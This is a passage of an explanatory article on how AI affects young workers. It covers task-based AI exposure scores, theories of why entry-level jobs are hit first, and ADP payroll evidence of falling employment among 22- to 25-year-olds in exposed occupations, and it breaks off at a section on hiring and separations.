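# Young workers and AI: entry-level jobs, retraining and lifelong learning

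## What do entry-level work, AI exposure and retraining mean?

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience in the occupation, though it may require years of schooling. A law graduate's first job at a firm of solicitors and a school leaver's first job in a call centre are both entry-level. In offices, beginners have typically spent much of their time writing first drafts, looking things up, entering data, writing simple code and answering routine questions from customers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that work. Economists disagree on whether employers are hiring fewer beginners as a result, and on how much training can help people who don't get an entry-level job.

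Researchers mostly have to identify entry-level jobs indirectly. Many count workers aged 22 to 25. In its *Employment Outlook 2026*, the OECD (2026), an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, used a classification of American job adverts that picks out words such as "junior" or "entry-level". The age count includes 24-year-olds already on their third job, and the word search misses adverts for beginners without such words.

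### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study technology and work usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine may take over some of them, speed up others and leave the rest alone. David Autor and colleagues formalised this view for the computer. As Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recount in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, computers replaced people in routine tasks and complemented them in tasks that call for thought or dealing with others.

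Take a junior analyst at an investment firm with a 40-hour week. The hours are invented, but the tasks are ordinary ones.

| Task | Hours | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising company reports and news | 8 | Do it, with the analyst reading over the result |
| Writing first drafts of memos and slides | 8 | Do it, with the analyst reading over the result |
| Updating spreadsheets with the firm's own data | 12 | Speed it up, given access to the firm's systems |
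| Finding out from colleagues why a figure looks wrong | 6 | Very little |
| Meeting clients and senior staff | 6 | Very little |

AI can do 16 of the analyst's 40 hours of work, but the firm still needs someone for the other 24. It could give the analyst other work for those 16 hours, take on more clients with the same staff, or hire three analysts next year instead of five. The list of tasks isn't enough to predict which it will choose. AI may also add tasks to the list. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, sorts a nurse's tasks into four groups: those that AI leaves unchanged, those it augments, those it automates, and new tasks it creates.

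### Exposure scores from ratings of tasks

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from OpenAI. The team used O\*NET, a US government database that lists some 19,000 tasks across about a thousand occupations. Raters judged whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. They labelled a task E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need extra software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately.

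The score in common use, β, gives half credit for the tasks that need extra software:

β = share of tasks rated E1 + ½ × share of tasks rated E2

For the analyst, with tasks weighted by hours, β is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%. With no credit for E2 the score is 40%, and with full credit it is 70%. (Eloundou and colleagues gave double weight to tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation; weighting by time is a later refinement.)

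By the β score, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of the tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Exposure was higher in jobs that take longer to prepare for. Among five groups of occupations ranked by preparation, the lowest had no workers in occupations more than half exposed, compared with 34.5% in the second-highest, where many graduates look for a first job.

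The half credit greatly affects how many workers count as exposed. Human raters put only 3% of workers in jobs with over half the tasks exposed to a language model on its own, and up to 49% once they allowed for other kinds of generative model and for software that did not yet exist. Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the tasks with seven newer AI models and traced most of the difference from the 2023 scores to the tasks that receive half credit. The version of their index that they adjusted to records of actual use had fewer exposed workers than the original at half credit, but more at zero credit. They call the credit a choice "that no data can settle", which seems right.

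Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and they disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. It is less clear whether the ranking of occupations is steadier than the level of exposure. Lund and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure measures and found them weakly correlated, some negatively. Several of those measures predate language models, so part of the disagreement may be because they cover different technologies.

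### Exposure scores from records of use

Another approach looks at what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised use of Claude to the tasks in O\*NET. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, uses this data to build a score called observed exposure. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude.

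The two kinds of score differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and was 67% for data entry keyers. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage. The 2023 raters marked authorising drug refills for a pharmacy as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it.

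Low use of Claude is weak evidence that AI cannot help with a task. Mouchel and colleagues point out that lawyers may use specialist legal services, whose use does not appear in Anthropic's data. Observed exposure is also not an independent check on the 2023 ratings, because a task labelled E0 cannot count however often people use Claude for it. The evidence is stronger where the two measures agree, and *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) places financial and investment analysts high on both.

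Researchers can also measure AI exposure by asking workers about it. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) asked what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. The respondents are keen users and 30% of them work in computing and mathematical jobs, so the gap by experience is more informative than the overall share.

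### Automating and complementary use

AI use is automating when the system does the task in place of the worker, and complementary when the worker still does the task with the system's help. Anthropic's index classes a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no input ("translate this document") or merely sends the result back for changes. It calls the other kind augmentation, which Anthropic (2026) describes in the index's March report as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user's abilities. Massenkoff and McCrory give automating use full weight in their score and complementary use half, because they consider automating use more likely to affect jobs.

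The distinction describes how one person uses AI in a conversation, so it leaves out effects on other workers. A senior analyst who works through a memo line by line with Claude is a clear case of complementary use, but if a junior used to write that memo, the junior has still lost a task.

### Why a high score does not forecast job loss

Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate effects that help workers from effects that displace them. Their ratings concern time saved on a task. What an employer does with the saved time depends on how much more customers would buy at a lower price, what the new tools cost to install, and which tasks remain.

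Tasks that AI has not yet reached may protect a job for a long time. Massenkoff and McCrory cite Gans and Goldfarb, who describe jobs in which each task affects the value of the whole, so employment may hardly change until AI has reached every task. They also cite Hampole and colleagues, who find that higher average exposure to AI lowers demand for labour, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

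Past forecasts of this type are another reason for caution. A prominent study once classed about a quarter of American jobs as open to offshoring, but most of them were still growing healthily a decade later. For AI, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the scores with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034, which are themselves forecasts. They found a slight link with observed exposure, with projected growth 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure, and no link with the Eloundou scores alone.

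### Retraining, further training and lifelong learning

Retraining prepares someone for a different occupation, such as when a bookkeeper takes a course to become an electrician. Further training adds to the skills people use in their current job. The bookkeeper might, for example, learn to check accounts that an AI system has drawn up. Policy documents often call retraining "reskilling" and further training "upskilling". Lifelong learning is the broadest term and covers all learning after initial education, from a university evening course to informal help from a colleague.

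The difference affects who pays. An employer has a reason to fund further training, because it makes its workers more useful, but much less reason to fund a course that helps them leave. A graduate who has never had a job fits neither term well, because they have no occupation to leave and no current job to get better at.

### Three ways to estimate an effect

Suppose 60% of the people who finish a training course have a job a year later. That figure alone doesn't show how much the course helped, because many of them would have found work without it. Serious evaluations try to estimate that number.

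A randomised trial of retraining allocates places by lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 500 places, those offered a place and those turned down should be alike on average in schooling, motivation and everything else. If 60% of the first group and 52% of the second then have jobs, the offer of a place raised employment by about 8 percentage points, though chance differences between the groups could make the true effect larger or smaller.

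Where there was no lottery, researchers can use a matched comparison, which pairs each participant with a non-participant of the same age, education and earnings history. They can match people only on what the records contain. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than the non-participants they are paired with, or more desperate, and the estimated effect of the course will include the effect of that difference.

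Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that since 2022 the US unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most AI-exposed quintile (one of five equal groups, sorted by exposure) and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. The estimate is 0.77 minus 0.85, or –0.08 points, close to no effect for workers of all ages combined.

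That reading holds only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI, and there are reasons to doubt this. Massenkoff and McCrory note that during the pandemic, unemployment rose far more among less exposed workers, who tend to work in person. A review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists other ways exposed occupations may differ, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, and tariffs. Researchers therefore look for a pre-trend, a difference in trend that existed before the event being studied. Finding none makes the comparison more credible, but it cannot rule out a second shock that arrived at the same time as AI.

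Researchers cannot randomly assign AI across an economy, so evidence on its effect on jobs comes mostly from comparing exposed and unexposed occupations. The randomised trials of AI tools that SIEPR collects measure how fast people finish particular tasks over a short period, and do not show whether their employers later hire fewer people. Training programmes, however, can be tested in randomised trials.

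### Why a hiring slowdown hits newcomers

When a firm stops hiring, its current staff can mostly keep their jobs. If a firm of 100 people loses ten a year and replaces them all, half with beginners, it hires five beginners a year. If it stops hiring but dismisses nobody, its workforce shrinks by a tenth that year and it hires no beginners.

Employers also tend to cut entry-level hiring hardest in a downturn, according to earlier research cited by the OECD, and young people in work are more often on fixed-term contracts, which end first. AI could similarly reduce entry-level hiring without causing dismissals. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and US payroll records show employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations falling mainly through slower hiring. Brookings is wary of companies' own accounts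 because a manager may prefer to blame a hiring freeze on AI rather than on earlier over-hiring.

Such a slowdown is easy to miss in unemployment figures. Massenkoff and McCrory note that many young Americans who have not yet found a first job have no occupation recorded in the household survey. Others go back to studying or stop looking for work.

### Youth unemployment in 2025 and 2026

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, put unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds worldwide at 12.4% in 2025, or 67 million people, according to Reuters' *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (2026). The rate was 12.3% in 2023. The share of young people not in employment, education or training edged up to 20%, or more than 257 million. At most 67 million of them were unemployed, so at least 190 million were neither studying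 nor counted as looking for work.

Youth unemployment rose slightly worldwide but more in some regions. In North America the rate went from 8.3% to 9.8% in two years. The rate was highest in the Arab States, at 26.2%, and was 15% across Northern, Southern and Western Europe. In poorer countries few young people can afford to wait for a good job, and nearly nine in ten young workers are in informal employment, without adequate legal or social protection. The ILO estimated that 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the occupations most exposed to AI. Assuming, for illustration, that a tenth of those jobs disappeared, about 5.6 million young workers would be affected, mainly in rich countries.

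The OECD found an unemployment problem specific to young graduates in its richer member countries. It subtracted the unemployment rate of the whole working-age population from that of graduates aged 23 to 29 who had left education. This gap has widened in every country analysed. The equivalent gap for young people without a degree has grown recently in the United States and Canada, but not in Australia or the euro area. The graduate gap began to widen before the pandemic, and so before language models were in use at work, which is one reason the OECD judges their role limited so far.

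## Why might AI replace beginners before experienced workers?

An AI exposure score covers a whole occupation, so a lawyer in the first week of work and a partner with 30 years' experience get the same score. Job adverts make it possible to compare senior and junior positions separately. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million American adverts by the tasks they listed and found that senior positions were more exposed on average than junior ones. If AI does replace beginners first, there must be a reason beyond the share of their tasks it can do.

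### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language, is written down and can be taught from texts. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from working beside experienced people. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives the example of a caseworker who learns which clients need closer follow-up.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, the core of formal education, and complements tacit knowledge. New graduates have spent years acquiring codified knowledge but have had little chance to acquire tacit knowledge, so on this theory AI competes with them while helping their managers.

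Levy Yeyati and colleagues turned the idea into a model of pay. A worker's output depends on practice-based knowledge, T, and on a stock of codified knowledge, Z, which adds what the worker learned at school, E, to what AI supplies, M:

Z = E + M

If school has given a worker 10 units of codified knowledge, one more unit raises the stock by 10%. Once AI supplies another 10 units, one more raises it by only 5%, so employers have less reason to pay extra for schooling. The prediction about experience also assumes that employers cannot easily make up for a lack of practice with more book knowledge (formally, the elasticity of substitution between Z and T is below one). Practice then becomes the bottleneck when AI makes codified knowledge plentiful, so employers pay more for practice. The gain should be largest early in a career, when people learn fastest on the job.

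Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested this on US pay data from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Before the release, each extra year of schooling raised pay in the most exposed occupations by about 7.5%. Afterwards, that gain fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. The pay gain from another year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people three years into a career, did not change at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 points at 25 years. The fall may have happened because some of what long-serving workers know has become obsolete.

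The changes are small. In total, a four-year degree adds about 2% less to pay than it otherwise would have, and the first five years of experience add a little over 1% more. This shift disadvantages graduates with no experience, but the data cover only people with jobs, so they cannot show whether employers turned more beginners away.

If tacit knowledge protects experienced workers, they should be less safe in occupations that need little of it. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis compared experienced and entry-level pay in 205 occupations. The median gap was 40%, but under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers. After 2022, each additional standard deviation of AI exposure went with wage growth that was 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations where experience brings no extra pay,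 and about 0.2 points higher in those where it brings a lot.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the theory against employment data, which support it better for experienced workers than for young ones. Jobs for experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this link holds after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Jobs for young people grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but that link is no longer significant after the same adjustment. The researchers measured codified knowledge largely by the schooling a job requires, so they can hardly separate it from the share of graduates.

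### Seniors who supervise AI

Another theory concerns how firms divide up work. In law, finance and consulting, seniors have traditionally handed tasks to juniors and checked the results. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, describe how seniors could instead give those tasks to an AI system and check its output.

Whether a firm gains by replacing beginners with AI depends largely on how long the AI's work takes to check. Suppose a senior accountant spends ten hours a week checking the work of two juniors. If AI's drafts also take ten hours to check, the firm gets the same output and saves two salaries, minus the cost of the software. If AI's errors are harder to spot and checking takes 25 hours, the firm loses another 15 hours of its most expensive labour each week, and the juniors may be better value.

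On this theory, employers should want at least as many experienced workers as before. Rost and Stephany expected to find this when they surveyed managers in Germany, but the managers thought AI would reduce their hiring of both experienced workers and beginners over the next two years, with a larger cut for beginners.

### The complexity of juniors' tasks

Rost and Stephany argue that whether AI replaces juniors depends on the tasks they do. A manager can specify a standardised task exactly, give it to an AI system and check the result. That is harder when the task calls for judgement and knowledge of the firm.

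They tested this in mid-2026 in an experiment with managers of 1,435 German firms in the information economy and manufacturing. The managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity, with the work randomly described as either standardised entry-level tasks or complex ones. Those given complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and rated human oversight as more important, by 0.15 points.

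This is evidence against the idea that employers will cut juniors whatever the work, but the managers were answering a hypothetical question. Half a point also doesn't amount to a refusal to use AI, and managers will probably consider fewer tasks too complex for it as the systems improve.

Even if complex tasks protect junior jobs, they may not protect beginners. A firm that keeps only the hard part of a junior job will look for people who can already do it, so the job can keep its entry-level title but no longer be open to people without experience. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that American vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. In the junior adverts that remained, employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication, as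 Rost and Stephany recount. Wang and colleagues found similar rewriting across the economy. From late 2023 the average AI exposure of job adverts fell, and about 40% of the fall came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, while 52% came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs.

### Easy tasks, expert tasks and pay

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) examine which of a job's tasks a machine takes over, as well as how many. They define expertise as the ability to do a task that most people could not do without training. Expertise brings higher pay and keeps out of the job people who lack it. Their model assumes that workers must be able to do every task in their job that machines don't, and that more expert workers can do less expert tasks but not the reverse.

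An accounts clerk enters invoices, which a school leaver can learn to do in a day, and works out why the books don't balance, which takes training. Suppose software takes over a quarter of the job.

- If the software enters the invoices, the clerk spends more time on discrepancies and produces more of what the firm finds scarce. Pay rises. But the firm no longer has easy work with which to occupy an untrained recruit, so fewer people qualify.
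- If the software finds the discrepancies, the remaining work is entering invoices and chasing missing ones. Almost anyone can do it. More people enter the occupation, and pay falls.

The software takes over the same share of tasks in both cases. In the first case, the job becomes better but harder for a beginner to get, while in the second it becomes easier to get but pays less.

Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but those tasks were mostly the easy part of the accounting job and the part of the inventory job that required expertise.

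| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson (2026), in lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, use taxi driving to illustrate the loss of expert tasks. Drivers once had to know a city's streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40% above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249% above it in 2018, while their pay fell by 5% relative to other occupations. Ride-hailing apps also made the trade easier to enter in those years, so navigation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

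Davis points out that tasks based on codified knowledge are the expert part of a new graduate's job but the inexpert part of an experienced colleague's. AI that does these tasks should therefore raise the experienced worker's pay and lower the graduate's, even within one firm. Klein Teeselink and Carey's analysis of job adverts from 39 countries gives this some support. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), they found that pay falls where AI can do the specialised tasks, as in junior software engineering, and rises where it does the routine ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) summarise the result more cautiously in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, saying that advertised pay rose where AI did routine tasks but did not rise where it did specialised ones.

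Under this theory, if AI takes over the expert part of junior jobs, more people should do those jobs for less money. But US payroll records show fewer young workers, with base pay roughly unchanged. Wages may be slow to adjust, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest.

When AI makes an occupation easier to enter, the newcomers may also be experienced workers from related occupations rather than beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe how AI guidance could let nurse practitioners do parts of a diagnosis that once required a doctor, and let paralegals draft documents that once required a lawyer. In a simulation of workers changing occupation, about 80% of the long-run effect of lower entry barriers appeared within nine years. The payroll records cover only three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, which may be too short to show much of this effect.

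### Why AI might add entry-level jobs

In several experiments, AI tools raised the output of novices more than that of experienced workers. If a beginner with AI can do nearly as much as a colleague on twice the salary, a firm has a reason to hire beginners. The firm could also get the same work done with fewer of them.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, separate three effects on the demand for juniors. AI takes over some of their tasks, cuts the hours needed for the rest, and may let juniors do work that used to go to seniors. When a firm needs all the tasks done together to make its product, only the third effect adds to junior employment. They looked for this effect in job adverts from firms that had adopted generative AI. Tasks that AI can do became less common in the adverts for junior jobs, as the theory implies, but senior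 tasks did not measurably move into those adverts.

A firm might still need more juniors if it sells more. For example, a firm might write 2,000 market reports a year, each taking 20 hours of junior work and 10 hours of senior work. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, the firm employs 20 juniors and 10 seniors. AI then halves the junior hours per report and leaves the senior hours unchanged.

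| Growth in sales | Reports a year | Juniors needed | Seniors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 150% | 5,000 | 25 | 25 |

If sales grow by a fraction g, junior employment becomes (1 + g)/2 times its old level, so it falls unless sales at least double. Senior employment rises with any growth in sales. A gap between juniors and seniors can therefore open up even at a firm that benefits from AI.

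Halving is a drastic assumption, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the productivity gain in most workplace experiments at 15 to 30%. With gains of that size, a firm needs only 15 to 30% more sales to keep the same number of juniors.

How far sales grow depends partly on price. Suppose a senior's hour costs twice as much as a junior's, and everything other than labour makes up a fifth of costs. Junior labour is then 40% of the cost of a report, and halving it cuts the total by 20%. Assume that the firm passes on the whole saving and that AI itself costs nothing. For sales to double when the price falls by a fifth, the price elasticity of demand, ε, must satisfy

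0.8^(−ε) = 2, which gives ε ≈ 3.1

Each 1% off the price would have to raise sales by about 3%. If junior labour were the firm's only cost, the price would halve and an elasticity of 1 would be enough. When beginners' pay is a small part of the price, the elasticity has to be much higher to protect their jobs, so the common claim that jobs are safe as long as demand is elastic (ε above 1) does not hold. One firm can also double its sales by taking customers from its rivals, but this only moves junior jobs between firms.

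Demand matters for Autor and Thompson's theory too. Their model assumes an elasticity above 1, and they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Several of these forces could operate at once, but each on its own would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Main force | Beginners' jobs | Beginners' pay | Experienced workers |
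|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces codified knowledge | Fewer | Lower relative to experienced staff | Better paid where practice matters |
| Seniors supervise AI | Fewer | No clear prediction | In greater demand |
| AI does a job's easy tasks | Fewer, with higher requirements | Higher | Better paid |
| AI does a job's expert tasks | More | Lower | Worse paid as others enter |
| AI helps novices most, and sales grow fast | More | Steady or higher | Depends on sales |

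The US decline has come mainly through reduced hiring rather than dismissals, but this tells us less about the cause than it might seem. Cutting hiring is usually the cheapest way for a firm to shrink, whatever the reason, and the law may leave it little choice. In Sweden, according to ProMarket, last-in-first-out rules constrain dismissals, and most of the adjustment has also come through hiring.

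Timing may be a better guide to why beginners are affected first. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release and sooner than automation usually takes effect. They suggest that these firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to make unnecessary, though they cannot test this directly with their data. If they are right, junior hiring should recover at firms where AI does less than expected.

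Pay and headcount are more useful together, because a fall in both would suggest weaker demand for beginners, while lower pay with more jobs would suggest easier entry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in pay by exposure to AI, but their records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations.

The gap in the payroll records is concentrated among workers aged 22 to 25, which fits both the codified-knowledge theory and the supervision theory. This pattern does not show whether youth or inexperience is the problem. If tacit knowledge of their occupation protects workers, a 45-year-old who has just changed careers should fare as badly as a 23-year-old graduate, but records that sort workers only by age cannot show whether that happens.

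## Are US employers hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs?

US employers have been hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to payroll records and government data. The fall is large within those jobs, but total employment of people in their early twenties has fallen only slightly.

The most detailed figures come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which handles pay for firms with over 26 million workers. For the August 2026 revision of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into quintiles by β score, based on GPT-4's ratings of the tasks.

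Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the quintile most exposed to AI. The decline appears when workers are separated by age.

### The 19% gap

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed quintiles fell by about 11% over those three and a half years. In the other three quintiles it grew by about 10%. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level. It reached 89%, so the shortfall is

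1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

Young people's jobs in exposed occupations fell by 11%, not by a fifth, and growth in less exposed jobs accounts for about half of the gap. If the less exposed jobs had held steady, the gap would have been 11%.

The arithmetic also explains why total employment at these ages fell by only 1.9%. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022. For every 1,000 young workers, the changes were roughly these:

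| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, had exposed jobs kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

Exposed occupations lost 63 jobs and the others gained 43. The last column is not an estimate of what would have happened without AI, because some young people in the less exposed jobs might otherwise have taken exposed ones. Each person who becomes a warehouse worker instead of a bookkeeper widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. If 50 of the original 1,000 jobs had moved from exposed to less exposed occupations, the gap would be 18% with no loss of total employment.

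Young workers still fell behind older ones. Their total employment slipped, while employment grew in every older age group in the sample. The largest rise was 11%, among people aged 35 to 40.

### Ages and occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared each quintile with the least exposed one, using a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018. The table gives the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points.

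| AI exposure | 22–25 | 26–30 | 31–34 | 35–40 | 41–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-lowest quintile | +3.9 | +4.0 | +2.5 | +5.0 | +4.1 | –2.9 |
| Middle quintile | –1.3 | +2.5 | +1.7 | +5.3 | +6.5 | +1.3 |
| Second-highest quintile | –14.5 | –6.4 | –4.5 | +0.3 | +6.5 | +1.5 |
| Highest quintile | –17.9 | –4.8 | –1.4 | +0.1 | +3.1 | –0.9 |

The margin of error on the –17.9 is about 7 points either way. The –6.4 for people in their late twenties is also unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the other figures are too close to zero to rule chance out.

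As AI exposure rises, employment of the youngest group drops sharply between the middle quintile and the next one up, then only a little further. The three lowest quintiles include labourers, cleaners, cooks, nursing assistants, nurses and lorry drivers, while software developers and customer service staff are in the highest. The comparison is largely between young people in offices and young people in manual, care and service work. These jobs differ in much besides AI exposure, including education, scope for remote work and how they were faring before ChatGPT.

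The decline extends beyond a few large occupations. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed quintile but in only about 30% in the most exposed. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the estimate for young workers. The researchers also tried five other measures of AI exposure, and on each, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 10 to 13%.

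Employment has weakened more for young women than for young men. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard of ADP data, 65% of early-career women worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, compared with about 51% of men. Women's employment has also grown more slowly within each group, including the least exposed, so the lab attributes the AI-related part of the gap mainly to the occupations women work in.

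Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile has fallen by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their workforces use Claude, employment fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use. That is what one would expect if AI were responsible, but a state's use of Claude is weak evidence of which of its employers have adopted AI. ADP's records are anonymous, so the researchers could not link them to data on adoption by individual firms.

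### What the payroll sample leaves out

The sample of ADP clients overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers in the US, underrepresents shops and restaurants, and includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. Compared with national surveys, it also has a larger share of AI-exposed occupations and shows a bigger gap for young workers.

Following a fixed set of firms prevents changes in ADP's client base from distorting the trend, but it also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. If an insurer stops hiring graduates and a new five-person company hires them instead, the sample captures only the drop in hiring at the insurer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that version has few very small firms too.

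A less obvious weakness is that about 30% of workers have no job title in the records. The researchers filled in many of the missing titles from the same person's earlier or later records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile is 12% below its November 2022 level with these added titles and 8% below without them. The researchers conclude that filling in titles does not drive their findings. Employment in this quintile falls either way, but the fall is a third smaller without the added titles.

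### The earlier figures of 13% and 16%

The study's latest figure of 19% is not comparable with the headline figures in earlier versions, so the three do not form a series. The first version, in August 2025, gave 13%, and a version that November gave 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stated in the November version that the 16% was a relative decline after controlling for shocks to each firm. The 13% was adjusted in the same way, but the 19% was not.

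The adjustment compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time. This can matter a lot, as in an invented example where a software company employs 10% fewer people in every type of job and a hospital employs 10% more.

| Young workers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, exposed jobs | 80 | 72 |
| Software company, other jobs | 20 | 18 |
| Hospital, exposed jobs | 20 | 22 |
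| Hospital, other jobs | 80 | 88 |

Across both employers combined, exposed jobs fall from 100 to 94 and other jobs rise from 100 to 106, a gap of 11% by the simple measure. Within each employer, the two kinds of job change at the same rate, so the adjusted gap is zero. The simple measure better describes the jobs open to young people, while the adjusted one comes closer to measuring whether employers treat exposed jobs differently from others.

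In the latest data, the adjusted estimates show a fall of about 7% in the most exposed quintile and 11% in the second most exposed. If the researchers keep only firms that meet the stricter hiring thresholds of their first version, the estimates are 5% and 12%, and the 5% is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They acknowledge that these estimates became more sensitive after they improved how they matched occupations and filled in missing job titles. The within-firm evidence for the most exposed occupations is weaker than it looked in 2025, even though the simple gap has grown.

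Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple gap because it requires no modelling choices, though they still have to choose where to divide the occupations. They divide them between the third and fourth quintiles, where the break in young people's employment occurs.

### Growth since July 2025

By the simple measure, the gap took 32 months to reach 15% in July 2025, then grew by about four points in 11 months to reach 19% in June 2026. It widened steadily, with no sign of acceleration, although AI systems improved a great deal over the same year.

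ADP's research arm now publishes monthly updates. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July, Richardson put the annual fall at 3%, the 34th month of decline in a row. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months, so its earlier growth seems to have stopped.

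The smaller fall in July could be the start of a recovery or an ordinary monthly fluctuation. In its October 21 update, the Stanford lab said the declines in exposed occupations were persisting and deepening. These updates cover a slightly different set of firms from the August study because the five-year window moves forward each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revised study, that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

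People in their late twenties may be starting to see a smaller decline in employment in highly exposed jobs. In July, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in these jobs and 1.8% higher in the least exposed. Some people in this age group will have been in the youngest group when the decline began.

### Hiring and separations

Employment in an occupation can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave. To distinguish the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker was at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation whenever a worker was no longer at a firm where they had been the month before. They totaled each over 12 months and divided by the number of workers employed at the start.

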